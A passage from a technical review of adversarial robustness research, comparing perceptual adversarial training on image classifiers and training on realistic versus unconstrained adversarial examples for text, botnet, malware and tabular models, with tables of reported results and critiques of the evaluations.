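| $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
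| $\ell_2$ attacks | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| Worst of all four | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

Self-bounded PAT only matched the model trained on all four attacks, but it took a quarter of the time to train. The AlexNet-bounded version did better but lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images.

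PAT is a poor choice for a defender who knows the attacker will stay inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball. Its accuracy under that attack was about 29% to 30%, compared with 49.0% for training on the attack directly. Under $\ell_2$ attack, PAT was also 13 to 15 points less accurate than $\ell_2$ training.

Some of the broader robustness extends to image corruptions that are not adversarial. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the models on images with random noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, and compared each model's loss of accuracy with AlexNet's. On ImageNet-100, self-bounded PAT's loss was 37% of AlexNet's, and the $\ell_2$ model's was 41%. On CIFAR-10, however, the $\ell_2$ model handled random noise better than PAT did.

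### The size of the training perturbations

PAT's union accuracy depends heavily on the size of the training perturbations. Fast-LPA normally omits the final projection step. When Laidlaw and colleagues added it to keep every training image within the bound of 0.5, the union accuracy of self-bounded PAT on CIFAR-10 fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Training without the projection at a bound of 0.4 gave a similar 4.9%. They conclude that leaving out the projection helps because it increases the effective bound. For AlexNet-bounded PAT, lowering the bound from 1.0 to 0.7 reduced union accuracy from 27.8% to 16.7%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 71.6% to 80.0%.

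The CIFAR-10 test attacks had an average LPIPS distance of 1.13, measured with AlexNet, so a training bound of 1.0 prepares a model for changes nearly as large as those in the test, although the kinds of attack are new to it. Laidlaw and colleagues say they chose a smaller bound for the self-bounded version because its network assigned shorter distances to the same attacks. The test attacks therefore somewhat influenced the training, even though no PAT model trained on them.

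Perturbation size also explains why, in the CIFAR-10 experiments, AlexNet-bounded PAT had higher accuracy under the spatial attack (64.5%) than a model trained on that attack (53.9%). When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the bound used to train that model, its accuracy rose to 76.1%. For colour attacks, doubling the bound raised the accuracy of the model trained on them from 65.0% to 81.2%, well above PAT's.

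But larger perturbations of one kind don't produce broad robustness. The two specialists with doubled bounds had union accuracies of 0.2% and 0.0%. PAT seems to need both the variety of changes within an LPIPS bound and a bound large enough to cover the test attacks.

PAT also attacks only the training images that the network already classifies correctly. When Laidlaw and colleagues attacked every image instead, the self-bounded model's union accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 21.9% to 26.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.4% to 74.5%. Comparing union accuracies alone would therefore favour whichever model gave up more accuracy on unaltered images. That trade-off does not fully explain PAT's lead, because on both datasets at least one PAT model beat an adversarially trained alternative on both measures. On ImageNet-100, for instance, the AlexNet-bounded model was slightly more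 accurate than the $\ell_2$ model on unaltered images and had twice its union accuracy.

### A stronger search inside the LPIPS bound

PAT did far worse against the perceptual set. LPA reduced the accuracy of the most resistant PAT models to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. Manifold regularisation, a defence that uses no adversarial examples in training, kept 9.1% on CIFAR-10, so training on perceptual attacks gave almost no advantage over it under LPA.

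Even these low figures could be too high, since LPA may miss errors. Liang, Liang and colleagues checked this in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (2022) using PyGRANSO, a general solver for constrained optimisation problems. They extended the work in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023).

PyGRANSO uses earlier gradients to estimate the problem's curvature and picks a direction that raises the model's loss while accounting for the constraints. It then tests how far to move in that direction. Most attacks stop after a fixed number of steps, whether or not they have finished. PyGRANSO stops when it finds no useful direction and the constraints hold within a small tolerance. If it reaches its step limit first, it reports how far it is from meeting those conditions.

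A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and each must stay between 0 and 1, which makes more than 300,000 constraints. Liang and colleagues combine them into one by taking the Euclidean length of all the violations, which is zero only when every value is valid. If one value is 1.03, another is −0.04 and the rest are valid, this length is $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.04^2}=0.05$.

They also cap their margin loss at 0.01. This loss is the highest score of any incorrect class minus the score of the correct class, so a positive loss means the attack has succeeded. The cap stops the solver from further raising the model's confidence in a wrong answer when it should be bringing the image back within the bound.

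The table shows their results on one AlexNet-bounded PAT model, for the 5,000 validation images of ImageNet-100 and an LPIPS bound of 0.5. An attack succeeds only if the final image is within the bound.

| Attack, with margin loss | Success | Final images outside the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual PGD | 38.5% | 0% |
| Fast-LPA | 56.8% | 41.6% |
| LPA | 97.0% | 0% |
| PyGRANSO with folded constraints | 100% | 0% |

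For every image, the solver found an example within the bound that the model misclassifies, so the model's true robust accuracy at this bound is zero. The Fast-LPA row confirms that the training attack often leaves the bound, which supports the explanation of why projection weakened PAT.

Perceptual PGD's result depends strongly on its settings. In tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, what appears to be the same model had 31.1% accuracy under that attack, so it erred on 68.9% of images rather than 38.5%. The choice of loss matters too, since the solver's success rate fell to 93.6% and LPA's to 80.5% with cross-entropy, the usual training loss.

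### Whether the bound is too loose

Zero accuracy within a bound of 0.5 would matter less if the bound allowed changes that people can easily see. Liang and colleagues think the bound is too large. They used the solver to look for the smallest LPIPS distance at which the PAT model errs. For all 85 images they tried, this distance was well below 0.5.

Whether 0.5 is a reasonable bound depends on what people notice. In the Amazon Mechanical Turk study, participants called 27% of LPA pairs different at that bound, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs, so the bound allows some visible changes. At half the bound, they called 14% different, and a PAT model still misclassified 76.5% of the images under LPA, compared with roughly a quarter without an attack. Tightening the bound therefore restores some accuracy, but the model remains weak against changes that people mostly miss.

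### Norm-bounded attacks on the same model

Liang and colleagues also attacked the AlexNet-bounded model within norm balls. They combined the solver's successes with those of APGD, an adaptive version of PGD that is part of AutoAttack. The table compares the model's remaining accuracy with the accuracy Laidlaw and colleagues reported under AutoAttack.

| Attack | Laidlaw and colleagues | Re-test in 2022 | Re-test in 2023 |
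|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$, budget 4.7 | 41.0% | 40.9% | 40.5% |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 4 on the 0–255 scale | 46.8% | 45.2% | 45.1% |

The extra search lowered PAT's accuracy against these narrower attacks by less than two percentage points, while its robustness to the full perceptual set disappeared. Nearly all norm-bounded, spatial and colour changes of the tested sizes lie within the LPIPS bound, and a model can withstand many of them even if, for every image, some other change within the bound defeats it.

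The re-test did not include spatial, colour or JPEG attacks, so it confirms only the robustness that PAT shares with $\ell_2$ training. It did not test the gain in union accuracy.

Liang and colleagues dispute that PAT generalises to new attacks at all. They measured how widely a perturbation $\delta$ spreads over the image with the ratio $\|\delta\|_1/\|\delta\|_2$, which is 1 for a change to a single value and grows as the change spreads out. Perceptual attacks produced patterns similar to those of $\ell_2$ attacks. They think this may explain why PAT and $\ell_2$ training give comparable accuracy against other attacks. This explanation fits the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and JPEG results on ImageNet-100, but not PAT's large lead on spatial attacks.

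Their other evidence comes from an $\ell_1$ attack, which limits the sum of all changes to pixel values. With a limit of 1,200, it reduced both the PAT model and the $\ell_2$ model to 0% accuracy. That limit is high enough to turn 400 black pixels completely white. People might well notice such a change, and Liang and colleagues report no test with human viewers. PAT is not meant to cover attacks that people can see.

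The $\ell_1$ result also conflicts with an earlier one from Liang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 49.7% against PAT with a larger budget of 2,400. The larger ball contains every change in the smaller one, so if both papers used the same model and scale, the earlier search must have missed many errors.

### Benchmarks with more kinds of attack

MultiRobustBench, the benchmark by Dai and colleagues, independently checks PAT's spatial robustness. It tests 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. None of the models was trained on all nine kinds. Three of them, an elastic distortion and two JPEG attacks, come from Kang and colleagues.

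A strong attack lowers every model's accuracy, so raw figures are hard to compare across attacks. Dai and colleagues divide a model's accuracy under attack $P$ by that of a specialist, a small network trained on $P$ itself:

$$\text{CR}(f,P)=100\times\frac{\text{acc}(f,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}.$$

If a model has 30% accuracy under an attack and the specialist has 60%, the model's competitiveness ratio is 50. The benchmark reports each model's average and lowest ratios across all 180 combinations of attack and strength.

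PAT had the best average on StAdv, the spatial attack that Laidlaw and colleagues had used, with a ratio of 50.35. This supports the part of the union gain that Liang and colleagues did not re-test. Elastic attacks also move pixels, but the best model against them was trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks and had a ratio of only 38.48.

PAT had the sixth-best average across all attacks. A model trained on three norm-bounded attacks with additional data had the best, 67.76. In the worst case, PAT came second with 3.04, just behind a method that also trains with Fast-LPA, which reached 3.30, and manifold regularisation came third with 2.47. Of all 16 models, these three had the lowest accuracies on unaltered images, about 72%.

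A ratio of 3.30 means that some attack leaves the model with at most 3.3% accuracy, because the specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%. Random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would give 10%. Each model's score depends only on the combination with the lowest ratio, out of 180. That combination may not involve an unfamiliar kind of attack, because the nine kinds include perceptual attacks like those in PAT's own training.

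Dai and colleagues also looked for ways to improve PAT. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average ratio but barely changed the lowest. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, because the model got worse against elastic attacks. Smaller networks generally did better than larger ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks are more likely to overfit to the attacks used in training.

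*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) later found that robustness also grows more and more slowly as ordinary training data increase. It compared vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Model size and careful data selection mattered more than the training method. The finding on model size seems to contradict Dai and colleagues, but their comparison covered only four network sizes under adversarial training.

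The gap between average and worst-case robustness remained large in 2025. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tested models on 12 attacks, including simulated snow, wood grain and kaleidoscope patterns. A model trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks had an average accuracy of 61.7% across the attacks, but its union accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly under every attack, was 13.2%. Its lowest accuracy under a single attack was 30.8%, so different attacks caused errors on different images. Adding a regularisation term during training raised union accuracy to at most 16.0%.

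A model trained on $\ell_2$ attacks did worse than the $\ell_\infty$ model in the same test, with an average accuracy of 46.0% and a union accuracy of 0.5%. Laidlaw and colleagues had found that $\ell_2$ training gave the higher union accuracy on both of their datasets. Their $\ell_\infty$ model had less than 5% accuracy under the spatial attack, compared with 43.5% for the one in the 2025 test, so the models or the attack strengths must have differed considerably. Union accuracy therefore measures robustness to a specific list of attacks at specific strengths, and a different list can reverse the ranking of two defences.

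## Whether training on constraint-satisfying examples stops realistic attacks

Perceptual adversarial training tries to prepare image models for unforeseen attacks. Defenders of loan, traffic or malware models have a narrower task, because most changes to a record are impossible and only the possible ones matter. But adversarial examples that make only possible changes are slow to compute, so defenders would like to train on the impossible ones that ordinary PGD produces.

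Training on unconstrained PGD examples could in principle stop realistic attacks within a norm ball, because a model that resists every perturbation in the ball also resists the feasible ones. In practice, training never makes a model robust to the whole ball, and PGD may focus training on errors that no real input can trigger. Realistic attacks can also fall outside the ball.

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested the idea on text, botnet traffic and Windows malware. In each field, they hardened one copy of a model on unrealistic examples that took little compute to generate, and another on the same number of examples from a realistic attack. They then ran the realistic attack against both copies.

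### What realistic examples cost

The table gives the average time each attack took to produce one example.

| Field | Attack | Seconds per example | Relative to the fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | 0.15 | 1 |
| Text | PWWS (realistic) | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| Text | TextFooler (realistic) | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Botnet | PGD | 0.12 | 1 |
| Botnet | FENCE (realistic) | 0.95 | 7.9 |
| Malware | PGD | 0.002 | 1 |
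| Malware | MoEvA2 | 36 | 18,000 |
| Malware | AIMED (realistic) | 45.3 | 22,650 |

At these rates, the 1,500 malware examples used for training take three seconds to generate with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED, which evolves real program files and runs them in a sandbox. MoEvA2 is nearly as slow as AIMED even though it searches over lists of features and never produces a working file, so giving up realism does not always save time. AIMED and MoEvA2 are both genetic searches that try many candidates for each example.

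The table leaves out the human work of writing down the constraints, or programming edits that keep a file working, and of running malware on an isolated machine. The attacker's task is easier. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that an attacker needs up to four attempts on average for one success, whereas a defender needs a whole training set.

### Misspellings and synonyms

For text, the attack that took less computation was DeepWordBug, which changes characters in influential words, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms, turning the same phrase into "faintly executed comedy". To check that only TextFooler was realistic, Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a spelling corrector over the successful examples from both attacks. It eliminated 87.4% of DeepWordBug's examples and 7.31% of TextFooler's.

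They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT, for one pass over the original texts and four passes over adversarial ones. The table shows the percentage of adversarial texts that each model classified correctly. None of the models trained on examples from PWWS, another synonym attack.

| Texts | Attack | Undefended | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
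| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | PWWS | 12.22 | 19.57 | 27.51 |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.45 | 28.01 | 44.95 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| AG News | PWWS | 32.37 | 39.87 | 45.72 |

Training on misspellings gave between an eighth and just over half of the benefit of training on synonyms. When Dyrmishi and colleagues extended training on DeepWordBug's misspellings from five passes to 20, the model never reached the robustness that five passes with TextFooler's realistic synonym examples had given. Generating the examples took about the same computing time in both cases, at 2.85 seconds per text for DeepWordBug (19 adversarial passes at 0.15 seconds) and 2.8 seconds for TextFooler (four at 0.7 seconds).

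The PWWS rows matter most because they show that training on one synonym attack helps against another, though not that it would help against an attack that rewrites whole sentences. Even the best-defended model for film reviews misclassified more than four in five of TextFooler's texts.

TextFooler is also less realistic than that label suggests. Dyrmishi and colleagues took their criteria from Morris and colleagues, whose raters often disagreed that TextFooler preserved the meaning of a text. Still, people usually give its altered reviews the right label, so most of the errors it causes are real mistakes by the model.

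### Botnet traffic

FENCE changes linked traffic features together so that its examples satisfy the constraints. All of its examples satisfied the written constraints for this dataset, and none of PGD's did. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained detectors for three botnets with each attack and tested them with FENCE. The table gives AUC, the percentage chance that a detector ranks a random botnet record as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing would give 50.

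| Botnet | Training | AUC on unaltered traffic | Correct under FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | Ordinary | 97.54 | 0% |
| Neris | PGD | 97.30 | 100% |
| Neris | FENCE | 96.61 | 100% |
| Rbot | Ordinary | 63.52 | 84.85% |
| Rbot | PGD | 63.52 | 100% |
| Rbot | FENCE | 59.64 | 100% |
| Virut | Ordinary | 79.96 | 70.84% |
| Virut | PGD | 78.75 | 100% |
| Virut | FENCE | 71.91 | 100% |

Here the impossible examples protected the detectors as well as the feasible ones did, took about an eighth of the time to compute, and did less damage to accuracy on ordinary traffic. (The prose of the paper gives 99.70% in place of 100%, which makes no practical difference.)

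Most of the evidence comes from Neris. The undefended Rbot and Virut detectors already resisted FENCE on most records, and the Rbot detector performed poorly even without an attack. Robustness is worth little in a poor detector, since one that flagged all traffic as malicious would be impossible to evade but useless.

A detector that scores 100% against FENCE may also still fail against other feasible attacks. FENCE relies on gradients, and gradient attacks have performed poorly on this data. CAPGD found no errors in any of five botnet-detection networks, but MoEvA2's gradient-free search then reduced one of them to zero accuracy. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested the hardened detectors with 100 steps of FENCE instead of the five used in training, which made the attack more thorough but still dependent on gradients.

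### Windows malware

The malware detector was a random forest with 24,222 features. Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained it on 1,500 examples from each of four attacks, including an unconstrained version of MoEvA2, and then attacked it with AIMED.

| Source of added examples | Examples that satisfy the constraints | Accuracy on unaltered files | Accuracy on malware under AIMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.60% | 76.25% |
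| PGD | 0% | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without constraints | 2% | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.20% | 95.24% |

Only AIMED's own examples helped. Raising the number of the others from 1,500 to 6,000 changed nothing.

The two MoEvA2 rows are the study's cleanest test of domain constraints because they share the same algorithm, detector and number of examples. Obeying the constraints made a difference of 0.4 percentage points, so satisfying the written rules does not explain why AIMED's examples were useful.

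### Direction, size and the features changed

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the three outcomes by comparing the changes that the attacks make. They measure whether two attacks push an input in the same direction with the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For size they introduce a ratio that they call aggressiveness,

$$\frac{D(x,\hat x)}{D(x,x^{nn})},$$

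where $\hat x$ is the altered input, $x^{nn}$ is the nearest original example that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants, and $D$ is the straight-line distance. A value of 0.5 means the attack moved half as far as the nearest genuine example of that class.

| Data | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, cheap attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
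| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

They conclude that training on unrealistic examples helps only if those examples change the same features as the realistic ones, in the same direction and by about the same amount. On the botnet data, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443, which carries encrypted web traffic.

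This account distinguishes malware from the other cases, but it does not explain why botnet training did better than text training. The two kinds of attack are as similar in direction on the film reviews as on Neris, and much closer in size, since FENCE moved Neris records four times as far as PGD did. Yet training on the examples that take less compute to generate gave all of the available benefit on Neris and less than a third of it against TextFooler on the reviews. The cosine figures for text are also less informative than they seem, because they come from the last hidden layer. Any successful attack has to move the input towards the other class there, so nearly any two attacks would probably look alike.

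For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues add that TextFooler's examples are more spread out than DeepWordBug's, with a dispersion score 71.7% higher on positive reviews. But the score is a sum of distances, so it also grows with the number of successful examples.

A simpler explanation is that the result depends on whether the training attack could have reached the realistic examples. FENCE stayed within the distance limit used in PGD training, so training had covered the region its examples came from to some extent. By contrast, DeepWordBug can't produce a synonym however long it runs, and AIMED went far outside the limits of the attacks on malware features.

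Those limits probably determined the malware result. MoEvA2 had a distance limit of 0.1. If the features ran from 0 to 1, as they do in its original framework, adding or removing one imported function would count as a change of 1, ten times the limit. That would explain why MoEvA2 altered only the features that describe how often each byte value occurs. Dyrmishi and colleagues suspect that the constraints on those features are easier to satisfy, but the version without constraints altered the same features. AIMED mostly changed imports, and 266 features changed in all of its examples.

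(AIMED's average of 42.26 may itself depend on a few extreme files. The published table lists no spread for AIMED and a spread of 629.34 for MoEvA2, whose average is 0.02, so the two entries are probably swapped.)

PGD was also at a disadvantage because a random forest has no gradients. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore computed the PGD examples on a neural network of similar quality and used them to retrain the forest. Examples that fool the network may not fool the forest, in which case retraining on them would do little to make it more robust. PGD also makes fractional changes to yes-or-no features, and if a decision tree splits such a feature at one half, a change of 0.01 won't affect which branch it takes.

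The malware experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of realism, because the realistic examples also involve far larger changes and were made for the right model, while the unrealistic ones were made for the wrong model. Isolating realism would require letting MoEvA2 change imports and move examples roughly as far as AIMED does.

The forest may have reached 95.24% by learning to recognise AIMED's edits instead of the malware underneath. Every AIMED example in the training data was labelled "malware", and the same 266 features had changed in all of them. Applying the same edits to harmless programs would show how many of those programs the forest now flags.

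Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples that don't help at a small scale never will, however much compute is used. They tested this by increasing the scale fourfold in two of the three fields, without changing the attack settings. The result is a good reason not to generate more of the same examples, but it doesn't show whether larger or different unrealistic changes would help. These are quick to try, since PGD can produce 22,650 examples in the time AIMED needs for one.

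### Retraining on feasible loans and traffic

Simonetto and colleagues had already retrained models on feasible examples in 2021, using MoEvA2 both to generate the examples and to test the models. The table gives MoEvA2's success rate in per cent, so lower is better. "Extra features" is their second defence, which adds artificial constraints.

| Model | Undefended | Retrained | Extra features | Both |
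|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, neural network | 97.48 | 85.20 | 80.43 | 77.43 |
| Botnet, neural network | 100 | 0.80 | 0 | – |
| Loans, random forest | 41.51 | 3.90 | 19.73 | 0.77 |
| Botnet, random forest | 5.41 | 4.67 | 6.63 | 4.67 |
| Malware, random forest | 39.30 | 37.69 | 28.52 | 28.98 |
| Phishing, random forest | 31.89 | 22.14 | 20.99 | 15.94 |

The botnet network is the most impressive case. MoEvA2 searched for 1,000 generations, needed no gradients, and was allowed four times the distance used to create the training examples. Training on those examples cut its success rate from 100% to 0.80% of records. This is better evidence of a real gain than the 100% against FENCE, although the test again used the attack from training.

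The same procedure did little to protect the neural network on loans. Tripling the number of training examples to about 94,000 lowered MoEvA2's success rate only from 85.20% to 82.00%. This may be partly because the network had trained on changes of at most 0.05 but faced changes of up to 0.2.

Retraining slowed the attack. MoEvA2 reached 84% success against the original loan network after 12 generations and needed 100 against the defended ones. This slowdown is not evidence of robustness, because the attack still succeeded.

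Simonetto and colleagues also retrained the loan network separately on feasible examples from MoEvA2 and from C-PGD, which adds constraint penalties to PGD. Both sets of examples started from the same loans. After C-PGD retraining, MoEvA2 still succeeded on 94.90% of loans. MoEvA2 retraining lowered C-PGD's success rate from 9.85% to 2.70%. Feasibility can't explain the difference in results, since both sets were feasible. MoEvA2's examples were probably more useful for training because it finds errors on far more loans and searches more widely around each one.

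The malware row shows that retraining on MoEvA2's examples barely protected a forest-based malware detector from MoEvA2 itself. So the gap between feature lists and working files can't be the only reason that retraining failed to protect against AIMED. Retraining on these examples seems to give such a detector very little protection against any attack.

### What the extra features change

Each extra yes-or-no feature is true when exactly one of two important features is at or above its average. On the loan network, adding these features worked about as well as retraining (80.43% against 82.00%), and Simonetto and colleagues call it an effective alternative.

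It is doubtful that this training improved the model. The results for the loan network separate altered loans that fooled it from those that also satisfied every rule.

| Defence | Fooled the network | Fooled it and satisfied the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.90% | 97.48% |
| Extra features | 93.33% | 80.43% |
| Retraining | 89.00% | 82.00% |
| Both | 89.23% | 77.23% |

(The last figure appears as 77.43% elsewhere in the same paper.) The extra features lowered the feasible success rate by about 17 points, of which 6.6 came from loans that no longer fooled the network and 10.5 from loans that fooled it but broke a rule. With retraining, more of the drop came from loans that no longer fooled the network (10.9 points) than from loans that broke a rule (4.6). The split is approximate because MoEvA2 optimizes for fooling the network and satisfying the rules at the same time, and would fool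 the network more often if it could ignore the rules.

The distance limit may matter even more. Simonetto and colleagues pair up the most important features until the number of pairs approaches a quarter of all features. In the botnet data, which have 756 features, 19 of them form 171 pairs. If one of the 19 crosses its average, the values for all 18 pairs that include it flip, each changing by 1. Together these flips add a distance of $\sqrt{18}\approx 4.24$, which exceeds the limit of 4. In the loan data, five features form ten pairs, and a single crossing adds a distance of 2, where the limit was 0.2.

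If the extra features count towards the distance, the defence prevents the attack from moving any important feature across its average, unless it moves all of them at once. This greatly reduces the set of allowed perturbations, which would explain a fall from 100% to zero without any gain in robustness. A real intruder has no such limit. Training with the new inputs also changes the model, but we can't tell from the published figures whether that made it harder to fool. Four loans in five remained vulnerable, presumably to attacks that moved no important feature across its average.

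### Defended networks under the Constrained Adaptive Attack

Adversarial training, which attacks the current model throughout learning, is stronger than retraining on a fixed batch. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues applied it to five types of neural network and tested the trained networks with the Constrained Adaptive Attack, which runs CAPGD and then MoEvA2. The training examples came from PGD, apparently without constraints, so this is another test of whether training on unrealistic examples protects against a feasible attack. The table shows accuracy under attack, in per cent, before and after adversarial training.

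| Network | Phishing addresses | Loans | Botnet | Intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9 → 56.7 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 45.9 → 65.1 |
| RLN | 10.8 → 56.2 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 94.0 → 97.1 | 60.9 → 66.6 |
| VIME | 49.5 → 69.8 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 40.8 → 94.0 | 50.3 → 52.1 |
| STG | 58.0 → 90.0 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 95.3 → 95.1 | 63.8 → 45.2 |
| TabNet | 11.0 → 91.8 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 5.3 → 58.4 |

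On loans, TabTransformer and RLN went from almost no accuracy under attack to nearly their accuracy on unaltered loans (73.9% and 69.5%). Retraining on feasible examples had not produced a comparable gain for the earlier loan network. The networks and distance limits differ, so these results can't show which method is better, but they suggest that repeating the attack during training can matter more than whether its examples are feasible. In their 2026 fraud benchmark, Zeng and colleagues trained on constrained examples instead and also found a clear gain on loans, with smaller gains elsewhere.

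The botnet figures are less reliable because the attack ran its genetic search for only 100 iterations. At that setting, the undefended RLN network also scored 94.0%, but it fell to zero at 1,000 iterations. VIME's rise from 40.8% to 94.0% could therefore partly reflect a search that stopped too soon.

Some networks lost most or all of their accuracy on unaltered loans. STG's fell from 66.4% to 15.6% and TabNet's from 67.4% to zero. These figures cover only the class an attacker would start from, in this case loans the model should reject, so TabNet's zero means it approved all of them.

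A model can also fail in the opposite way, by assigning too many records to the attacked class, which would make it seem more robust. For example, a network that called every web address phishing would score 100% on phishing addresses with or without an attack. TabNet's accuracy on unaltered records rose from 93.4% to 99.5% on phishing and from 79.7% to 98.4% on intensive-care patients, and a shift towards the attacked class could be part of the reason. Precision would reveal such a shift, because it falls when a model raises false alarms.

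### Synthetic training data and the TabularBench results

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, extended these tests to more than 200 models and added a malware dataset. Their table shows several cases where adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack, although they write that it improves it in all cases. For example, STG's accuracy under attack on the loan data fell from 53.6% to 12.1%.

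Their main addition is synthetic training data. Five generative models trained on each dataset produced synthetic rows, and a sixth method, Cutmix, combined half the features of one row with half the features of another from the same class. Half the rows in every training batch were synthetic. The attacks in the evaluation started only from real records.

Every type of network benefited from at least one of the six methods when it was combined with adversarial training, but no method was best everywhere. Cutmix, the simplest, came first in 7 of 20 combinations of network and dataset. It splices rows together, and a row made from two loans would usually break the instalment formula unless repaired, so this result is a further hint that training data need not be feasible to be useful.

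Synthetic data also helped some defences withstand larger changes. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the distance limit from 0.5 to 5 on phishing addresses, TabNet's accuracy fell to zero with adversarial training alone but stayed above 40% when synthetic data was added.

The feasible attack was necessary for evaluating robustness, whatever data the models were trained on. Among models with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignored the constraints was unrelated to robustness to attacks that obeyed them. A defender who chose a model by its score under ordinary PGD could easily choose one that was vulnerable to feasible attacks.

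On malware, all five undefended networks kept between 93% and 97% accuracy under attack, and Simonetto and colleagues describe them as completely robust. That is hard to accept because the attack had a distance limit of 0.5. If yes-or-no features again run from 0 to 1, adding even one import to a program would exceed that limit. AIMED adds imports freely, and it enabled nearly a quarter of the malware detected by Dyrmishi and colleagues' undefended forest to evade detection.
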